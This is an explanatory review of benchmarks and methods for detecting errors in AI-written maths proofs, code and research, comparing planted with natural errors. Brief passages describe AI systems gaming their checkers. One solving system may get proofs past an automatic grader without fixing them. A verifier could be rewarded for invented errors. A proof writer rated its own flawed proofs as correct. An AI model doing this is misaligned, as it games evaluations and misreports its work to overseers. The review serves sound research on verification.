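Open models from 2024 wrote the solutions in ProcessBench, and nearly 90% of its problems have a short final answer. A checker that can solve such a problem can tell from the final answer whether to look for a mistake. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a much harder test, *Hard2Verify*. They took 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam competition for undergraduates, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. Of the 200 solutions they kept, 78.5% are for open-ended problems, which usually require a proof.

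Fifty-two annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labeled all 1,860 steps. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review. Under the strict grading rules, a step was wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or used a theorem without checking its conditions. The annotators approved 58% of the steps but only 42 complete solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

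For the first three columns below, the task was to find the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench. For the last column, the prompted models judged every step, and a solution counts as rejected if the model marked any step as wrong.

| Checker | Sound solutions accepted (%) | First errors located (%) | Score | Flawed solutions rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6 | 62.7 | 69.7 | 93.7 |
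| gpt-oss-120B | 78.6 | 49.4 | 60.6 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.0 | 25.9 | 39.3 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.6 | 28.0 | 37.3 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 17.6 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 16.5 |

Qwen's large PRM drops from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3. Llama-3.3-70B drops from an average of 58.0 to 2.5 because it approves nearly everything. Pandit and colleagues found this pattern throughout the weaker prompted models, which still accepted correct steps but recognized almost no wrong ones. Skywork's PRM does the opposite and rejects even most of the sound solutions.

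A blind guesser would score about 12 on this test, because the solutions average just over nine steps and a guess would rarely land on the first wrong one. Qwen's PRM does clearly better than that, and Skywork's does not. Pandit's team describes Qwen's PRMs as performing well below random guessing, but they define a guesser as one that gets half of the flawed solutions and half of the sound ones right. The PRM results are less certain than the others because their percentages are consistent with testing on only about half of the solutions, with just 18 sound ones for Qwen's PRMs.

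Much of the difficulty is in naming the exact step. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed solutions but located the first error in only 63% of them. The prompt accounts for part of this gap. GPT-5's location score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when Pandit's team made it judge every step and took the first step it marked wrong as its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 points with this method, but some weaker models lost about 10.

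One of the missed errors is in Gemini 2.5 Pro's proof for a 2023 IMO shortlist problem. The proof shows that two expressions are equal at one point, then treats them as equal everywhere. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, approved the step. As in the puzzle about Alice and Bob, nothing in the text looks wrong, and a checker has to ask whether the argument covers every case.

Longer reasoning helped. On the task of judging every step, gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority of up to 16 quick verdicts barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B. Claude's mistakes were the easiest for both GPT-5 and Gemini to catch, and Gemini's were the hardest.

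Pandit and colleagues find another result encouraging. On most problems, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude each labeled a larger share of the steps in their own solutions correctly than they had written correctly, which the paper takes to suggest that checking is easier than solving. But a model that approved all its own steps would label exactly as many correctly as it wrote correctly, so catching even a few errors can make it score higher at checking. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which task is harder.

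### Grading whole proofs

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can grade proofs as competition judges do. Its IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 model-written answers to 30 IMO-level problems, and each answer has a human grade from 0 to 7. The model under test sees only the problem and the proof, and must sort the proof into one of four groups of about equal size: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partly correct (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

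The best result was 54.0%, by OpenAI's o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 44.3%, and the version of Gemini Deep Think that had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO got 50.2%. Confusing "correct" with "almost correct" lowers these scores as much as confusing "correct" with "incorrect". Luong and colleagues also measured the average distance from the human grade, which for the gold-medal model was 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 points out of 7. Many of that model's mistakes were therefore small, and 54% shouldn't be read as the rate at which the best model notices that a proof is broken.

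The same team reports a result that looks much better for an automatic grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its average grades for 14 models had a correlation of 0.93 with human grades on the advanced problems. Two differences explain most of the improvement. The automatic grader received a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it could compare each proof with a correct one. Each average also covers 30 problems, so mistakes on single proofs can cancel out. A grader can therefore rank models well and still be unreliable on individual proofs. Luong's team found that their grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down unusual but correct solutions.

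Such a grader is least trustworthy when the system being graded has been working to satisfy a similar grader. For this reason, *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which studies a method for solving competition problems with existing models, includes both automatic and expert grades. It treats a gap between them as a possible sign that the system has learned to get proofs past its checker without fixing them.

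### A verifier trained on proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a generative judge for proofs and then used it as the reward model for a proof writer. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model attempt them, and had mathematicians score a sample. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with small gaps got 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier writes a list of problems with the proof and then its own score *s′*. Its reward, if it used the right format, was at first

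$$R = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

where *s* is the mathematicians' score.

Under this formula, a verifier that correctly scores a proof 0 gets the full reward even if it invented the error it describes. Shao's team therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems exist and justify the score, and they multiplied the reward by its rating. The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. Because the meta-verifier had also supplied part of the training reward, an independent check might find a smaller improvement.

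The proof writer also had to assess its own work. Its reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the quality of the proof and 0.24 to the accuracy of the assessment. A writer that produced a worthless proof could still earn 0.24 if it rated the proof as worthless, but it earned nothing if it rated the proof as perfect. Before this training, the writer tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

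For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues ran 64 separate analyses of each candidate proof and kept revising until one proof passed all of them. If each analysis has only a 10% chance of detecting a certain flaw, and the analyses are independent, the flaw has about a 0.1% chance of surviving all 64. But false alarms add up too. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per analysis, a correct proof passes all 64 only 27% of the time. And if the verifier can't identify why a step fails, every analysis will miss the flaw.

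Experts graded the resulting proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Every proof of a fully solved problem had passed all 64 checks, and on most of the problems it did not fully solve, the system correctly identified what was wrong with its own attempt. These results are strong evidence that a trained verifier can guide a search to correct proofs at competition level, but they are indirect evidence about error detection, because a strong proof writer makes fewer mistakes for the verifier to miss.

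### Research proofs in 2026

Above competition level, reliable labels are so expensive that tests are very small. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses 21 research proofs that experts had judged, ten of them invalid. A standard check, in which a model reads the whole proof and gives a verdict, found the errors in eight of the ten. With so few invalid proofs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The paper concludes that a model can still wrongly accept formal-sounding arguments in areas of mathematics where its knowledge is weak.

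*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) introduces a test with 16 AI-written proofs of research-level statements, 13 of them flawed. Referees' explanations of the flaws yielded 24 separate errors, and a checker gets credit only if it gives both the right place and the right reason. In ProcessBench, a model can get credit for pointing to the right step for a bad reason. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which goes up to doctoral-level mathematics, frontier models missed critical errors, and the models that wrote the best proofs were not always the best at checking them.

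In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them a day later over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. A sign error is about as small as a mistake can be, similar in size to the errors in the mutated programs and the buggy code in RewardBench. Reward models catch most of those errors when they can compare the faulty code with a correct version. But the model made the sign error itself, in new mathematics, and nobody had a correct version to compare it with.

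The three errors in 722 manuscripts include only those that led OpenAI to withdraw a manuscript within a day, so they don't give an overall error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the other 719 manuscripts are all correct, that each manuscript has 300 steps, and that a checker wrongly flags one good step in a thousand. It would raise a false alarm on 26% of the correct manuscripts, or about 186 of them. Even if it caught all three real errors, only about one flagged manuscript in 60 would contain one. A mathematician would still have to read every objection, even though this checker's false-alarm rate is a twentieth of that in the earlier example.

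### What formal checking removes and what it leaves

Mathematicians can avoid this problem by writing proofs in a language such as Lean, in which a small, trusted program checks every inference. If a Lean proof has a sign error that breaks the argument, the program rejects it. The program doesn't raise false alarms on valid steps, so the length of the proof no longer matters. The difficulty of the mathematics doesn't matter either. The Xena Project (November 2026), in *… and the proof is checked in Lean*, reports that about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with code of this kind.

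Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people or models still have to check that the statement means what the manuscript claims. Subtraction is a well-known source of errors because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The claim that *a* − *b* is never negative is false in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean will accept a proof of it if the author has declared *a* and *b* as natural numbers. A wrong sign in a definition can likewise lead to a valid proof of a theorem the author didn't intend.

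The written proof can also differ from the formal one, so a reader who wants to understand the result, or a developer who wants to train a model on the explanation, needs to know whether the prose is correct too. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses formal verification as evidence for where the first error occurs in an ordinary written proof. It reports separately whether a system recognizes a flawed proof and whether it identifies the right step. On Hard2Verify, performance on these two tasks differed widely for both GPT-5 and Gemini.

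*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to produce training labels instead of final verdicts. A model writes a proof in ordinary language together with a matching Lean version, without feedback from Lean. Lean then checks each step. Many steps fail only because the model got Lean's syntax wrong, so a second model removes those cases and keeps the failures caused by mathematical errors. This produced 152,000 labeled steps from 10,634 proofs, with no human labeling. On three of four outside tests, a verifier trained on these steps did better than one trained on PRM800K. It also selected better proofs for IMO-level problems.

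These labels avoid the main fault of Monte Carlo estimates because they don't depend on whether a solver can finish the problem. But they do depend on two things Lean can't check. If the formal step is correct but the sentence beside it is wrong, the sentence still gets a good label. And if the second model mistakes a mathematical error for a syntax problem, the error is left out of the training data. This is most likely to happen with subtle errors, which current checkers also miss.

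## Planted and natural errors compared directly

Earlier comparisons give conflicting hints about whether an error's origin by itself affects how well reward models detect it. In trial versions of RewardBench 2's factuality section, reward models did worse on errors a model had made by accident than on errors it had made when told to. But in Paul's collection of code pairs, where programmers had made most of the bugs by accident, six reward models ranked about 80% of the pairs correctly.

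A reward model receives only the text of a solution, so it gives identical solutions the same score whether their errors are planted or natural. An error's origin can therefore matter only if the errors that people and programs plant differ from those models make in their type, their location, or how they leave the rest of the solution. A few studies of both kinds of error show all three differences.

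### Inserted bugs and bugs that raters had found

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model at OpenAI, to critique code by quoting parts of a program and commenting on what is wrong with them. They compared it with ordinary ChatGPT and with paid contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on a program.

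The team tested the critics on two sets of programs written by ChatGPT, mostly in Python. For the inserted bugs, contractors added a subtle mistake to a program and described it as if they had found it in a code review. The team asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. For the natural bugs, the team used programs that had received a low score during ChatGPT's normal training and in which the rater had pointed out a clear problem.

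Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs. (The margin of error on the second figure corresponds to about 450 independent comparisons.) The human critiques also differed between the two sets, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that CriticGPT is weaker on natural bugs. The natural set included only bugs that a person had already noticed, and McAleese's team found that people reviewed those programs more thoroughly than the ones with inserted bugs. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average. So in this study the inserted bugs were harder, at least for people, because the contractors had tried to make them hard.

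The effect of training is better evidence that an error's origin matters. CriticGPT learned mainly from inserted bugs. Compared with ChatGPT, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues report that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. However, they measured whether a critique mentioned the known bug for inserted bugs, but whether it covered every serious problem for natural ones, so the size of the difference means little.

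Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both sets, probably because raters often disagreed about which critique was better without a known bug to refer to. A search procedure that produced longer critiques also helped on both sets. Longer critiques catch more bugs but also report more that don't exist, and all the models reported imaginary bugs more often than people did.

People had already caught all the errors in the natural set, so the team also looked for errors that people had missed. They ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. Evidently, first readers overlook natural errors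 fairly often, and a test built from reported bugs leaves those errors out.

The critics did much worse on contest problems. McAleese's team sampled ChatGPT many times on each of a set of hard problems to get one passing and one failing program. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the passing one without running code. Showing them a critique of each program did not significantly improve their choices. The bugs were natural and the problems were harder, so either or both could explain the worse result. The team also used an early critic and only one critique per program, and suspected that this was too little computation to find bugs in programs that had taken so many attempts to produce.

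### Mutants and real security bugs

Software testers have long created mutants, like the altered MBPP programs, and counted how many their tests catch. This method, mutation testing, is useful as long as tests that catch more mutants also catch more real faults, even if the two aren't equally easy to catch. McAleese's results suggest that planted and natural bugs are partly related in this way. Several changes improved detection of both, but training mainly on planted bugs made success at catching them a less reliable guide to success at catching natural ones.

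*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) applied mutation testing to explanations instead of code. It began with natural bugs, using 64 pairs of C functions. Each pair contained a function from before and after a real security fix. The unfixed version had a use-after-free bug, meaning it used memory after releasing it. A model saw one function at a time and had to say whether it was vulnerable.

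| Model | Correct verdicts (%) | Pairs with both versions called vulnerable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59 | 42 |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | 46 | 58 |

A model that guesses on 128 functions could easily score between 41% and 59%, so even the best results are barely above chance. These are recent models, and the two versions of a function are usually very similar, as in RewardBench's code pairs. But the models judged each version separately, and whether a function is safe often depends on other functions that they weren't shown. These differences may explain much of the large gap between these results and the scores above 95% on planted code bugs.

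Many of the correct verdicts also had bad explanations. No model named the right type of bug in more than 16% of the vulnerable functions. In one case Claude Sonnet 5 justified its verdict by citing a published vulnerability that was in fact a different kind of defect.

To find such flaws automatically, Hu and colleagues built a judge called VERA. The model under test must fill in a structured record that lists the relevant variables, every operation that allocates, frees or uses memory, the path through the code and the verdict. VERA then runs eight checks on the record, most of which are fixed rules and the rest of which use a language model. Nobody had labeled the errors in such records, so the team made their own by altering valid records, for example by removing a step or reversing the verdict. They tested VERA on these altered records before using it on real records from six models.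 They report that VERA exposes 87% of the reasoning errors that a judge reading free-form explanations misses, and that flawed reasoning is as common behind correct verdicts as behind wrong ones.

Each type of planted error in this test corresponds to one of the judge's eight checks. For example, one alteration makes a step refer to a path that the record never declared, and one of VERA's rules checks for undeclared paths. Catching that alteration shows that the rule works, but it is little evidence of how well the judge would detect other kinds of errors in real explanations. To address this, Hu's team separately examined whether their eight categories cover the failures of real models. That is a useful check on the categories, but it doesn't replace a set of real records in which experts have marked every error.

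### Altered PRM800K solutions

Two tests of step-by-step mathematics can be compared because they use problems from the same collection. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to include errors of specified types, such as false statements, contradictions and missing conditions. The benchmark has 6,216 solutions with 83,456 labeled steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the solutions and judged more than 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable.

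A checker has to label every step in PRMBench. Its score combines how well it identifies the wrong steps with how well it identifies the good ones, and random guessing gets 50. ProcessBench, where the errors are natural and the task is to name the first one, has a set that also comes from MATH. Several checkers have results on both, including these four:

| Checker | ProcessBench, MATH set (natural errors) | PRMBench, all types (planted) | PRMBench, false or contradictory steps only |
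|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 88.9 | 68.8 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 80.6 | 68.2 | 73.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 78.7 | 63.6 | 68.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 53.6 | 65.1 | 68.5 |

Three of the four checkers score higher on natural errors, even though guessing scores far below 50 on ProcessBench. One reason is that PRMBench counts some mathematically correct steps as errors. Qwen's process reward model (PRM) scored 50.4 on redundant steps, no better than chance, but 73.7 on false statements. A PRM trained to find wrong steps has not been trained to flag steps that are correct but unnecessary. But even on false and contradictory steps, all four checkers score well below the human score of 84.3.

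Skywork's PRM seems to be the exception, since it does much better on PRMBench than its ProcessBench result suggests. Song and colleagues report two very different PRMBench results for it. Their main table gives the 65.1 shown here, while a later analysis gives 36.2 and shows the PRM rejecting about 70% of the correct steps. Perhaps they used a different threshold for the second result. The four checkers in the table, one of them with a doubtful result, are too few to show whether the two tests rank checkers similarly.

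PRMBench shows that planted errors can be hard to detect. GPT-4o flagged 58% of the bad steps while accepting 83% of the good ones, and ReasonEval-7B, a smaller PRM, flagged only 21% of the bad steps. On RewardBench, GPT-4o picked the correct program in at least 94% of the pairs in every programming language. The errors in both tests are planted, so their origin can't explain the difference. RewardBench gives the model the correct version for comparison, and it uses short programs instead of 13-step solutions to competition problems.

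Song's team also compared seven PRMs' PRMBench scores with their best-of-8 results and found almost no rank correlation (−0.05). They interpret this as a sign that PRMs can be exploited through wrong steps that lead to right answers. But the best-of-8 results all lie between 72.7% and 75.1%, so their order could be mostly chance.

### Which kinds of errors people plant

Number changes are among the easiest errors to plant, but they may be a small share of the errors that models make. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed a number in a correct solution and had the model continue from there, to study how models recover from mistakes. To see whether such mistakes happen naturally, they examined 200 GPT-4 solutions to simple word problems that had apparently gone wrong. They discarded 126, for reasons such as a wrong reference answer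 or an ambiguous question. Of the 74 real failures, 7 involved the kind of calculation error they had planted.

Yee and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that their planted errors are realistic. It does show that such errors occur naturally, but about nine in ten of the natural failures were of some other kind. The large number of discarded solutions also shows that on easy problems, where a strong model rarely fails, many apparent natural errors are really faults in the test.

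The results also depended heavily on the size of the planted error. GPT-4 still reached the right answer on 79% of grade-school problems when the team added 1 to a number, and on 98% when they added 101. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 32% and 79%. A larger error is presumably easier to notice whether a model has to recover from it or report it, though the two tasks aren't quite the same.

Whether the later steps repeated the error mattered even more. When the team changed a newly calculated number once, GPT-4 recovered on 79% of the grade-school problems. When they also changed it where the solution next used that number, GPT-4 recovered on only 26%. A solver that makes a mistake normally carries it forward because it hasn't detected the error. Editing only one line instead creates a contradiction with the later steps, which a checker can find without redoing the calculation.

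Omissions are another difference. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted three types of errors in explanations of moral judgments about 400 scenarios, each with an image and text. Six models that can read images caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the invented details, but only 30% to 68% of the omissions, in which a necessary premise or step was missing. People showed the same pattern.

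The team then had GPT-5.2 sort the flaws in the six models' own explanations, and two people who reviewed a sample agreed with it 92% of the time. Omissions were the most common flaw, found in 56% to 68% of the explanations. A test that plants omissions, contradictions and invented details in equal numbers would therefore overstate how well a checker detects natural errors. For example, a hypothetical checker that catches 90% of contradictions, 80% of invented details and 45% of omissions would score 72% on the balanced test. If 62% of natural errors are omissions and the rest are evenly split between the other two types, the same checker would catch 60% of them.

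The checker's instructions also had a large effect. When asked a general question about errors, a model caught 31% of the omissions. When the prompt described the three types of error, it caught 79% with no more false alarms. With a prompt specifically about omissions, it caught 90% but also wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations. Park and colleagues studied moral judgments, where people may reasonably disagree about whether a premise needs stating. Still, the detection rate under the general prompt was low partly because the model hadn't been told specifically what to look for, and the same may be true of checkers for mathematics and code.

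### The same errors in different places

If the types of error were the only problem, planting the right types in the right proportions would solve it. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* tested this idea on multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. The researchers trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions. In a fifth of these solutions, a program had inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by a statement that the step was a mistake and then by the correct step. The training taught the models to write the statement and the correction but not the wrong step.

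To test the result, the researchers cut solutions off right after the first error and had the trained model continue. The program had inserted some of the errors, and the rest were natural errors by a twin of the model, trained on the same tasks without inserted mistakes.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognized (%) | Natural errors recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 billion parameters), multiplication | 100 | 78 |
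| Gemma 3 (1 billion), multiplication | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 billion), Sudoku | 94 | 8 |

Qwen's model didn't always fix the errors it recognized. It corrected 99% of the planted multiplication errors but only 40% of the natural ones. In a quarter of the failures on natural errors, it repeated the same wrong step.

The planted errors were realistic, at least for multiplication. For each model, the researchers took 100 natural multiplication errors and had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of each of those steps. The model's exact wrong step appeared among them in 95% to 99% of cases. The researchers ran this check only for multiplication, so the Sudoku result, which shows the largest drop, might partly reflect a worse match between planted and natural errors. Gemma's fall from 83% to 20% is the clearest result, because the program could reproduce 99 of that model's 100 natural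 errors.

The planted errors covered the natural ones, but this was not enough because the program placed them at random, while a model makes mistakes where the calculation is hard for it. Suppose a model checks each step by redoing it and catches an error only if it gets the right result. Suppose also that nine steps in ten are easy, with a 0.1% chance of a mistake, and one in ten is hard, with a 30% chance. The model catches 97% of randomly placed errors because most are on easy steps. But 97% of its own mistakes are on hard steps, where it gets the right result only 70% of the time. It catches about 71% of its own mistakes, even if they look just like the planted errors. If it makes the same mistake every time it attempts a given step, it catches none of its own mistakes.

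This invented example is consistent with the repeated wrong steps and with the researchers' view that natural errors depend on their context. The drop was at least as large in Sudoku, where a move is easy to check against the rules. This counts against another explanation they considered, that checking is as hard as solving, although that is plausible for multiplication.

A reward model usually scores another model's work, so it need not make the same mistakes as the solver. The problem remains to the extent that the same steps are hard for both. Iyengar's data suggest that they often are, since at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers. The models in the injection study were also very small, and larger ones might learn a more general habit of checking from the same training.

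### A method that kept its advantage

Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, report a more hopeful result. Their method, veracity search, uses the correct final answer to work out which steps are wrong. A language model receives a question *x*, a solution *z* and a list *v* that marks each step as true or false, and the method looks for the list that maximizes

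$$R(v) = P(v \mid x,z)\,P(y^* \mid x,z,v),$$

where *y*\* is the correct answer. The first factor is how plausible the model finds the labels, and the second is how likely it is to give the correct answer once it has seen them. The search starts from a reasonable guess and flips one label at a time. It always keeps a flip that raises *R*, and sometimes keeps one that lowers it so that it doesn't get stuck.

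The main tests used planted errors in 1,000 solutions for each of three tasks. In the logic and common-sense tasks, a program had a 50% chance of negating each statement. In grade-school mathematics, it changed numbers until half the steps were wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the search correctly labeled 95% of the logic steps, 93% of the common-sense steps and 75% of the mathematics steps. The best ordinary prompting methods, which also received the correct answer, scored 69%, 59% and 70%.

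Some of the planted errors are easy to recognize from their wording. The paper includes three altered common-sense explanations with a total of 15 steps, and the wrong steps contain phrases such as "is not" or begin with "Not true". A rule that marks every step with a negation as false would label 14 of the 15 correctly, as many as the search did. Three examples can't show how well the rule would do on the whole set, but the 93% may be weak evidence about mistakes without such wording. The altered math solutions contain visible contradictions instead. In one, 9 eggs at 1 dollar each bring in 18 dollars because the program changed the price but not the total.

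Kim's team was aware of this problem and also tested the method on natural errors in the logic and common-sense tasks. They report that it again did better than the prompting methods, but they call these results preliminary and ask for broader tests. This is evidence that an advantage found on planted errors can carry over to natural ones, which matters to a developer choosing between two methods. It doesn't show that detection rates carry over, because both methods could catch far fewer natural errors and still rank in the same order.

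The search also needs the correct answer, which a reward model normally doesn't have. To remove this requirement, the team trained a model on the labels the search had produced. It correctly labeled about 95% of the steps in logic problems without the answer, but the errors in those problems were again negated statements, like those in its training data.

### Errors in policy research

The fastest reported improvement comes from economics. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) wanted to check 1,000 papers on the effects of public policies that AI systems had written for their project between January and April 2026. They drew up CRED, a list of the types of errors such papers can contain, then built a benchmark to measure how many known errors an automated checker finds. In papers with a single known error, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors.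 By February 2026 the best model found about five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The improvement took about eighteen months, and the lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

The 99% figure is presumably for planted errors of types on the CRED list, because it is hard to collect papers with exactly one known error each without planting the errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott describe the figure as a measure of detection under a given classification. They also found that checkers missed more errors when a paper contained several, as a badly flawed paper might, and that the checkers' confidence was too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person could skip.

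The 99% also doesn't measure false alarms. A checker could find nearly every known error by reporting a large number of problems, most of them imaginary. The researchers had an expert help judge whether reported errors were real, but for an older model, Codex 5.5, which was the best at finding errors when they chose it. The two results therefore can't be combined, because they describe different checkers.

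The 1,000 AI-written papers should provide the natural errors. By September 2026 Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had scanned all of them automatically but were still analyzing the results. To estimate how many natural errors the scans missed, someone would also have to check a sample of the papers by other means. Even so, the rise from 30% to 99% on one kind of test is a good reason not to apply detection rates from 2024 to the models of late 2026.

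### Matching the difficulty

The injection study comes closest to holding difficulty constant. Its planted and natural errors came from the same tasks, the wrong steps were often identical, and the same model judged both kinds by the same rule. A large difference between the two remained. But the researchers matched the difficulty of the problems, not of the individual steps, and the steps where a model goes wrong are harder for it than average. Step difficulty may therefore largely explain the remaining difference.

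No study described here compares planted and natural errors of matched difficulty for reward models that score competition mathematics or large programs. PRMBench and ProcessBench share a source of problems but use different tasks and scores. OpenAI's inserted bugs were harder for people than its natural ones. Neither OpenAI's contest programs nor the security bugs in Hu's pairs had a planted counterpart.

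A matched test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could take problems that a solver sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and have experts locate the first mistake in a wrong attempt. They could then plant the same mistake at the corresponding step of a correct attempt and let the solver continue from there, so that the later steps follow from it. If reward models detected both versions equally often, planted errors could stand in for natural ones, provided that researchers chose the kind of error and its location carefully and let the solver continue from it. A second version could plant the mistake at a random step of the same solution. The difference in detection rates between the two planted versions would show how much of the gap between planted and natural errors comes from placing errors where the solver doesn't normally make them.
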